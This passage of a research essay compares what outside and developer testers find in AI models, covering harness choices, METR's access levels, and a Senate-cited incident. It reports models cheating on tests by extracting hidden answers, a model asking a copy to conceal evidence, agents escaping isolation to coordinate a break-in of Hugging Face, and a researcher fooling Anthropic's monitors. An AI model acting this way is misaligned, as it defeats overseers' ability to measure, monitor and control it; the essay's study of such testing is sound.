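At low effort, a tester with the standard harness would have paid nearly twice as much as one with the adapted harness and measured less than a fifth of the model's ability. Spending more wouldn't have solved the problem, since the most expensive of these runs scored 54.8% and the cheapest scored 98.6%. On games that the model solved with both harnesses, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens, so it would also help a tester who faces a rate limit.

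OpenAI had found the same problem with an older model in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game again each time, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

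ARC Prize chose its harness deliberately. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard set-up without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. That is a good reason if the purpose is to rank models, though even the ranking depends on the choice of harness. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). In ARC Prize's main list, Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, slightly behind Astra.

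For dangerous capability tests, however, the adapted harness is clearly better. Any paying customer can turn on the same two settings, and a criminal has no reason to use a harness that discards the model's plans. A tester who used the standard harness to judge whether a model is safe to release could badly underestimate its capabilities.

### What money or a memo can supply

Turning on the two settings takes almost no skill. OpenAI explained them in a short article, and a competent programmer could enable them in an afternoon. OpenAI has also written METR a guide to setting up harnesses for its models. A developer could just as easily write down the token budget it used, the time limits that caused trouble, and the number of attempts it allowed.

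Noticing the problem took more judgement. OpenAI's staff distrusted GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They then read its attempts at the puzzles and saw how little it remembered. An outsider could have done this too, and ARC Prize had already published an analysis of how GPT-5.5 failed at the puzzles, which prompted OpenAI to look more closely. But OpenAI's staff had a better idea of what to look for, because they knew its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view. OpenAI says this was not the first time it had traced a surprisingly low public score to a harness that threw away reasoning. If outsiders keep making the same mistake, a page of instructions would probably help them more than a training course.

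Outsiders have also built excellent harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the makers of an open-source toolkit for agents got a score of 99.95% from Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16% in ARC Prize's list. The two scores may come from different games, so we can't credit the whole difference to the harness, but the toolkit's makers needed no special access to the model.

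A company called Tufa Labs did well with much less. In mid-2026 ARC Prize awarded it first place in an interim contest for a harness in which a small open-source model plays the games by writing and running code. Faisal reports that by December Tufa Labs had won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. All the winning entries can run offline, so none depends on a developer's closed model. Tufa Labs' score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the standard harness, though the games were not the same.

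Tufa Labs had months to work on one well-known test. A team with three days and an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that time, but it could bring a harness it had built earlier and adjust it if the developer explained how the new model differed. Some outside harnesses also use a lot of compute to make up for limited skill, or skill to make up for limited compute. In 2025 the best outside system on an earlier ARC test scored 54% at about $30 per task, while the best commercial model on its own scored 37.6% at $2.20, according to ARC Prize.

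Test results also depend on both how many tokens a tester can pay for and how the tester decides to spend them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved 42% of questions with one long run and 61% with ten short ones. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with short runs. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds, so they overstate the benefit of short runs when a user couldn't tell which answer was right.

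Anybody can now copy these choices for the tasks in AISI's study. For a new kind of task, a tester would have to try several budgets on a few examples, see how the scores change, and decide whether a flat curve means that the model has reached its limit or that something in the harness is limiting it. These trial runs cost money, and a developer could shorten them by sharing its own curves. But telling the two cases apart takes practice, because a model that has lost its notes can look just like one that has reached its limit.

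## What happens when the same testers get more or less

Nobody has run the four-group trial that would properly separate skill from inputs, but in several cases the testers stayed much the same while their inputs changed. Developers' staff have tested a rival's models without their usual records, and METR has tested OpenAI's models with growing amounts of help. In July and August 2026, three outside investigators studied the same incident three times in under three weeks, with more data each time. Other things also changed in every case, so none of them isolates the effect of inputs.

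### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped models

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. The testers had the same skill and used the same tests as before, but had no training records or unreleased versions of the other company's models. OpenAI's staff used Claude through a public interface, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) warned that it could not compare the two companies' models exactly, because of differences in access and its "deep familiarity with our own models".

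In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to talk a model out of its standing instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted slightly better than o3. But OpenAI's human testers had found the user's messages by working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. The test could therefore show whether Claude shared those models' weak spots, but to find Claude's own, somebody would have to put as much effort into attacking Claude.

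The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. On prompts that OpenAI had developed against o3-mini, o3-mini answered safely 26% of the time and GPT-4o 50%. On a second set, made for OpenAI's deep research product, the order reversed, with o3-mini at 61% and GPT-4o at 40%. The two sets covered different subjects, which may explain some of the reversal. Still, a tester who had only one of the sets could easily have misjudged which model was safer.

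OpenAI also asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and a program scored the answers. Claude did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by the scoring program. These mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude, and they typically happened when a model redirected a request instead of refusing it outright. In one example, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people wanted a polite cover story for turning them away. Opus 4 told him to apply the same lawful criteria to every applicant, and the program marked this answer as a failure.

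OpenAI had presumably developed the scoring program mainly on its own models' answers. If so, the error came from unfamiliarity with Claude, and the staff corrected it using a skill they already had, reading the transcripts before trusting the scores.

Anthropic's staff were also unfamiliar with the models they tested. They relied on long simulated conversations about difficult, high-stakes situations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any one team to explore. OpenAI's response supports this view, because it valued Anthropic's tests on subjects it had not prioritised itself, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. OpenAI also said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities.

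So testers without OpenAI's records reached much the same broad conclusions as OpenAI's staff. This suggests that missing inputs do limited harm when the behaviour shows up in ordinary conversations. But the exchange covers only one of the four groups in the ideal trial, skilled staff without inputs, and nobody scored them against the developers' own staff on the same problems. Both companies also tested finished public models, so the exchange did not test whether outsiders miss faults that only a checkpoint or a training record would reveal.

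### Testers who change employer

AISI's chief scientist and chief technology officer both came from developers, and METR announced in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it had hired Tom Cunningham, an economist and former OpenAI data scientist. None of the three seems to have published a comparison of what they could find before and after they moved, or much about what limits them now.

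The access terms that testers' employers get are indirect evidence. AISI and Apollo Research both had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to a paper that miclchen cites. AISI has former developer staff in charge, but that evidently didn't get it more time than Apollo.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how one METR researcher got more access by spending three weeks inside Anthropic, playing an evil Claude that wanted to act without getting caught. With access to internal systems, the researcher could disable or fool Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, and concludes that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitoring as the researcher did.

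An outsider with a public account couldn't have learned any of this. Three weeks of access were enough to find these weaknesses, so a lack of skill probably wasn't what had kept outsiders from finding them earlier. But this is only one researcher, and Anthropic's engineers may already have known about some of them.

### METR's tests of three OpenAI models

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR's work on three later models shows what METR could conclude as it got more help.

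| Model | What METR had | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | An earlier checkpoint for 7 days, some of OpenAI's results, and background to interpret them | Ability between GPT-4o and o1, with only "limited safety assurances" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Access from four weeks before release, the model's reasoning, and answers to the assurance checklist | Unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and unlikely to pose three specific dangers |
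| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning, a harness guide, updated answers about training, other test scores, and reports of internal incidents | Unlikely to automate AI research fully, with some reassurance that OpenAI would notice severe misalignment |

METR had time only for quick experiments on GPT-4.5, in a harness optimised for o1. It could use OpenAI's own results to check that its findings were in line with the developer's, but it couldn't tell whether a better harness would have brought out more ability, or whether the model was deliberately doing badly. According to the system card, stronger assurances might need testing during development, testing for sandbagging and accounting for known gaps in elicitation. OpenAI had done the first of these itself, running automated tests throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints.

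According to METR, the AI review that searched GPT-5's reasoning for sandbagging also detected many cases of cheating. These cases would have been harder to spot from the model's answers alone. METR still did not assess the model's alignment or risks such as misuse.

METR had the most help with GPT-5.6 Sol, and got its least certain measurement. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's method, the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

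P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR finds the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures, so results on the longest tasks strongly affect h.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate answers designed to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. METR could count these attempts in three ways.

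| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle range is so wide, reaching more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The first and last rows are rough limits on what the model could do honestly, since it might have solved all or none of the tasks on which it cheated. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

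More access could help METR find the cheating, but METR would still have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to learn what the model would have done without cheating. METR also suspects that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. These are faults in the outside tester's own test, and fixing them takes skill and work. They also affect tests of released models. Drawing on METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

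OpenAI shared scores with METR from other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of others, so METR judged that it couldn't fully automate AI research. The extra inputs made that conclusion possible, but it depended more on OpenAI's figures than on METR's own measurement.

OpenAI gave METR reports of incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found the reports somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. But it added that fewer reported incidents from a later model could be more worrying, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says it can't tell whether this has happened by testing a model before release, because it would need deep access to the company's internal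 systems.

METR also hired researchers and developed new methods during these 16 months, so better conclusions may partly reflect better testers. The models also became much harder to measure. GPT-4.5 had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, and the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 20 times that. The wide range of estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't show that access was useless.

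METR produced three of its 15 listed evaluation reports without any company involvement, all on Chinese models. A tester can estimate what a model does on a set of tasks with little more than access to the model. The privileged inputs mostly helped METR judge how far to trust such an estimate.

### Reading company records

In early 2026 METR moved from studying single models to studying the companies that build them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR could read the raw reasoning of the companies' internal models, and the companies told it how they used and monitored their agents.

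METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very robust. METR says its broad analysis and deep access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

METR thought that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because none of the companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. METR concluded this from information about how the companies had built the models. It also tested the models without written reasoning, but failure on a few tests would have been weaker evidence than knowing that the design rules out long unwritten reasoning. The companies also said that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

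Outsiders with access to records can find mistakes that insiders have missed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) sets out the company's case that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic published it with an independent review by METR, which asked written follow-up questions and interviewed employees. Although Anthropic's staff had better access to the facts than METR did, METR's questions helped them notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

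METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different amounts of information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the text of the internal report, and describe it as relatively lightweight. METR also had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

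METR reviewed one document at two levels of access, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. The two sections addressed different questions, and METR put much more work into the second. We can't tell what the lighter review would have found with the same data.

The larger project also produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR writes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Anthropic's staff presumably knew the material far better, but they still could not answer this question confidently.

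### Three visits to OpenAI

The best evidence comes from an investigation in which the same team worked with three successively larger sets of inputs. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to exchange messages. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes a timeline of what the investigators had and knew.

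| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Token limit per minute | What the team could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | 40 million | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | The main kinds of message and more about the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | Which agents wrote and read most messages, and the order of events |

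OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported that the data were too incomplete for confident conclusions. After the third visit, it could report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, had looked like a stage in one of the agents' projects, but the team learned from the fuller records that it was the name of an agent that handed out much of the work.

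The team's skill also mattered, because it let them work out how much of the activity they were missing. During the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. Even with so small a sample, that result made it unlikely that they had even half of the relevant activity. OpenAI searched again and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the exercise with a much larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity, and invited the team back to see a fuller set. In that set, the team traced 93 of 100 new messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely agent.

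OpenAI's staff had the records, but the outsiders devised a check that showed which records were missing. OpenAI then adopted the check, and it says the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

Besides more transcripts, the team had three times as many days by the end, ten times the token limit, and practice with the material. OpenAI's staff were also still learning about the incident and could explain more on each visit. Even so, the transcripts must account for much of the improvement, because nobody can trace a message to an agent without that agent's transcript, however skilled they are or however long they look.

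The compute was essential too. At 400 million tokens a minute, the 15-billion-token software test discussed earlier would take less than 40 minutes. The team used about $400,000 worth of tokens, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens each. The agents made mistakes that the team sometimes took a long time to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but no human could have read everything in six days.

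The outsiders and insiders had equal access in one respect. The outside team could not question the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away after the incident.

### What the companies could withhold

METR relies on developers for access and free tokens, which the developers can stop providing. Companies also had a good deal of control over what METR published.

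OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

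The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were better in this respect, since the companies had no right to approve the final text. They could still redact their own confidential information, and any of them could silently withdraw before approving its use. Four companies appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began the process and withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions.

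Anthropic could have vetoed the lightweight review of its risk report, but it removed nothing. In the assessment of research speed, where METR saw much more, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep the information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that important evidence was missing. Readers are in much the same position as METR was when it had to rely on a developer's unchecked answers, but they also have to trust METR.

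Outsiders don't always have to give up independence to get access. METR says the Frontier Risk Report involved more non-public information and more editorial freedom than its earlier work with companies. But outsiders still have to negotiate every new disclosure. *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author ran a process of this kind for several months, complains that evaluators have to justify in advance any information they want to make public.

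In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The team had seven questions to answer, including one OpenAI had added. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. These limits matter because officials rely on such work. A month after the report came out, METR's president testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

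METR praised OpenAI for sharing so much. It also said it had kept in mind, while writing and editing, that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested that the law should require this after any sufficiently serious incident if companies won't offer it voluntarily.

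## The skill gap that remains when inputs are equal

Some testers get far more out of a model than others with the same access. One of the hacking tests in CyberSecEval 2, which Meta published in 2024, requires a model to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of a program's allotted memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that when Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

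Neither Meta nor Google had trained GPT-4 Turbo, so this difference had nothing to do with training records or unreleased versions. According to Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Meta hadn't let models reason in writing or use tools, and it concluded from their low scores that the models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. In the next version of the tests, Meta listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but used the same method. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has got the most out of a model.

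### Academic tests of weaker models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for weak testing across the academic literature. They started with 112,303 records that mention language models and kept 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that test a named model on practical work in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they calculated

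gap = index of the best model on public sale at the time of the test − index of the best model in the paper

The median gap across the 12,668 papers with enough data was 10.45 points. The best public models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind the best one available.

Most papers don't report test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The size of the gap depends heavily on this assumption.

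| Test date | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 points |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 points |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 points |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 points |

Researchers who state the date may have a smaller gap because they are more careful in other ways too. But if most other teams ran their tests a year before publication, those teams' gap would be nearly as small, and much of the 10.45 points would come from slow publishing rather than poor testing.

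Secrecy can't explain the gap, because anybody could have bought access to the better models. Price might explain some of it. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat the comparison using only affordable models, to help separate cost from habit, but they didn't have the historical prices. They don't claim to know how much of the gap comes from price, publishing delays or researchers' choices. Researchers don't seem to be choosing weak models to make AI look bad, since the gap was no larger in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones.

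The papers' missing details are better evidence of a lack of practice. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this on or off. Of 524 papers on such models, only 21.2% state anywhere whether reasoning was on. About 72% of papers describe their prompting strategy, but of those on models that can use tools, only 5.6% report whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers report every setting that applied. These researchers seem to follow habits from a few years ago, when the prompt was most of what a tester controlled.

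Price and secrecy can't explain these omissions, because the most important details could be reported in about two sentences. But a team may have turned reasoning on and forgotten to mention it, so the figures measure what teams reported and are only indirect evidence of how they tested.

The study also reveals little about METR or AISI, whose staff test frontier models for a living. It does show that outside testers as a group vary a lot, and a customer may struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work".

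### Weak tests by developers

Working for a developer doesn't necessarily make people better at testing its models. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) gives an example where an outsider did much better. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks built by METR, on which a score of 1 is very roughly the level of a human expert. On part of it, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its own Claude 3.6 Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, an improvement only a tenth as large as the gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

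Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it aimed to reduce. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic should have discussed how much of the difference came from weaker elicitation. He admitted that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. METR had the advantage of knowing its own test well, and chance may have played a part, since Anthropic ran one task only four times.

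Google DeepMind changed one of its own results even more by counting differently. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate and each attempt were independent, eight attempts would be enough to produce this change:

1 − (1 − 0.15)⁸ ≈ 0.73

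The model was no more capable than before, but the higher figure is more relevant to the risk if users can easily pick the best of several attempts, as Stein-Perlman says they often can in research.

Developers' staff sometimes knew of better methods but didn't use them. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. It later allowed only one attempt on its AI research tasks.

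Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, makes a similar complaint in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He argues that developers underestimate risks because they don't test versions fine-tuned for a particular dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and he found little public evidence that it had followed through. A commenter called Daniel, whose team helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalls that everybody expected to get to fine-tuning eventually.

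In April 2025 Adler criticised OpenAI for dropping its safety framework's requirement to test fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Four months later OpenAI published its worst-case test of gpt-oss, which tested fine-tuned versions of the model. OpenAI had the skill to run such tests, so it probably omitted them earlier because of its priorities.

Stein-Perlman says his examples are cherry-picked because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples also concern models from 2025 or earlier, and developers may have improved since. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on in-house test software, large compute budgets or configurations that the public can't use. Those results can't show whether Anthropic's staff are more skilled than outsiders, because outsiders couldn't have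 run the same tests.

Skill also depends on the subject. The Frontier Model Forum says that its members may lack expertise in some fields, and that bringing in specialists saves developers from keeping a large permanent team for every possible risk. METR, an outside tester, also says it lacks expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A biosecurity specialist may therefore judge a biological test better than anybody at OpenAI or METR, but be of little use on a test in another field.

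### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris distinguishes between generating facts about a developer's models or safeguards, for example by running a hacking test or trying to break into the developer's network, and analysing evidence about risk, for example by judging whether the developer's results support its safety claims. Shlegeris suspects that the two jobs take very different skills, and doubts that people who break into networks need to work in the same organisation as those who write the overall assessment.

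The Frontier Model Forum's lists of qualifications support him. People who design their own tests of a model need to be good at elicitation, while those who review a safety argument need experience with such arguments and enough independence to question the assumptions behind them. Fathom describes a similar split in commercial AI auditing, where some people understand independence and evidence and others understand how AI systems fail.

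METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much a good analyst can find in someone else's evidence. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

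Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not a very low risk.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people thought the model met the threshold. Five of them had initially given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant before reporting the result. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of which allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

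METR had less information than Anthropic's staff, who had already reviewed the report internally. But METR had run experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, and learned from them to distrust people's own estimates of that effect. Anthropic's staff had enough information to notice that the survey's lowest answer option went up to 50%, but they needed more skill at designing surveys, or perhaps just a reader who hadn't worked on the report.

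METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though it thought the report's evidence was inadequate. It based its agreement partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and partly on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating research in a dangerous field. In an earlier review of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to enable a catastrophe through sabotage, METR (2026) also agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak.

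METR's reliance on its own tests is a reason to doubt that generating facts and analysing them should be kept far apart. Shlegeris suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts during the most dangerous period and that companies should report the rest. But someone who had read only Anthropic's RE-Bench results would not have known that another tester could more than double the score. If outsiders mostly analyse developers' results, they need some way to check how good the developers' elicitation was.

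Each privileged input helps with one or both of these jobs.

| Input | Use in generating facts | Use in analysing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Choosing which experiment to run next | Judging whether a score reflects memory, practice or general ability |
| Helpful-only versions, checkpoints and internals | Running tests that a public account doesn't allow | Repeating a test whose result looks doubtful |
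| Compute and testing time | Longer runs and more repeats | Reading very large sets of transcripts |
| Harness notes and internal tools | Avoiding faults that hide a model's ability | Checking whether the developer's own set-up was weak |
| Staff surveys, incident reports and internal reviews | Finding behaviour to reproduce in a test | Checking the developer's claims against its evidence |

An outsider who has a helpful-only version of a model but no training records might measure the model's score accurately but misunderstand what it means. Somebody with the records could spot a bad argument, but without access to the model they couldn't replace a bad measurement with a better one.

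### AI agents as testers

AI agents can now do some of the work that used to take trained people. *Frontier Lag* provides a measured example, though its agents read papers rather than testing models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash model read the titles and abstracts of all 112,303 records, decided which papers to include, and recorded details such as whether the abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general or only about the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor couldn't have afforded to hire people to do this. V4 Flash cost about 7% as much per token as the OpenAI model they had first planned to use.

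To find out how accurate it was, two people independently labelled a sample of papers, and 231 of these became the reference set. On the papers in that set, V4 Flash recognised about 75% of the abstracts with a general conclusion and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. It labelled about 42% of all the abstracts as general, which is too low because it missed so many. A simple correction is

true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

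= (0.42 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 0.53

Gringras and Salahshoor used a more elaborate correction and got 52.5%. People had to judge only about one paper in 80, and V4 Flash judged the rest.

That small amount of human judgement still had a large effect on the answer. When the two people disagreed, a language model settled the disagreement under the direction of one of them. The corrected share would have been 50.2% using only one person's labels and 58.6% using only the other's. More compute wouldn't have resolved this difference, because the two people disagreed about what counts as a general conclusion.

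Investigating a model is harder than sorting abstracts, and agents have so far needed human help to do it. The agent in AuditBench needed good prompt-writing software, and METR's agents in the Hugging Face investigation needed people to catch their mistakes. Stronger agents will probably need less help. Some elicitation is already routine, since AISI got large gains on two hard tests mostly by allowing bigger budgets.

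Agents will probably first reduce the value of routine skills such as writing many varied prompts, repairing broken test software and looking for odd behaviour in transcripts. It will be harder to replace people who can choose a useful question, suspect a result that looks too neat, or recognise when an agent's confident report is wrong. Those people may become more valuable, because each can direct far more work.

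An outsider who uses agents instead of skilled staff has to pay for their tokens, so part of the skill shortage becomes a compute shortage. Agents also can't test a checkpoint that the developer hasn't shared. Developers may have better agents because they can use unreleased and helpful-only models as investigators.

In the hypothetical trial described earlier, an agent that made outsiders as skilled as the developer's staff would help them find only 1 more problem if they lacked the privileged inputs and 2 more if they had those inputs.

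## What access rules and hiring would each fix

A law could require a developer to supply documents, model versions and more testing time within weeks, but it couldn't make testers more skilled. Access rules and hiring would also each leave a problem unsolved.

| What the tester lacks | Remedy | Who can supply it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of training | Documents, answers to questions | The developer | Whether the answers are true |
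| Unreleased versions, raw reasoning | Credentials | The developer | Which experiments to run |
| Compute | A budget, a higher rate limit | Any funder, plus the developer if the model is unreleased | Time to design the test |
| Skill | Recruitment, training | Governments, funders, the testers themselves | Current knowledge of the model |

### When one remedy needs another

In the invented trial described earlier, outsiders found 8 of 20 problems without the developer's inputs and 14 with them, while the developer's staff found 9 and 16. Suppose a weaker team finds 3 without the inputs and 5 with them, because its members can't tell which files matter.

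| Change | Extra problems found, good outsiders | Extra problems found, weak outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Give them the inputs | 6 | 2 |
| Replace them with people as skilled as the developer's staff | 1 | 6 |
| Do both | 8 | 13 |

A government should get access first if it relies on the good team and hire first if it relies on the weak one, though hiring alone would achieve less than half of what hiring and access would achieve together. Access rules would therefore probably help established testers such as METR and AISI the most, and academic groups that still use testing methods from a few years ago the least.

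People hired from developers need access too, because their knowledge of their former employer's models soon goes out of date. Unless the government institute that hires them can see new training records, it will have to keep hiring people who have just left a developer.

A law can also require tests that nobody yet knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, writes that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". Skilled people have to develop those methods before a right of access would help much.

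### The EU code of practice

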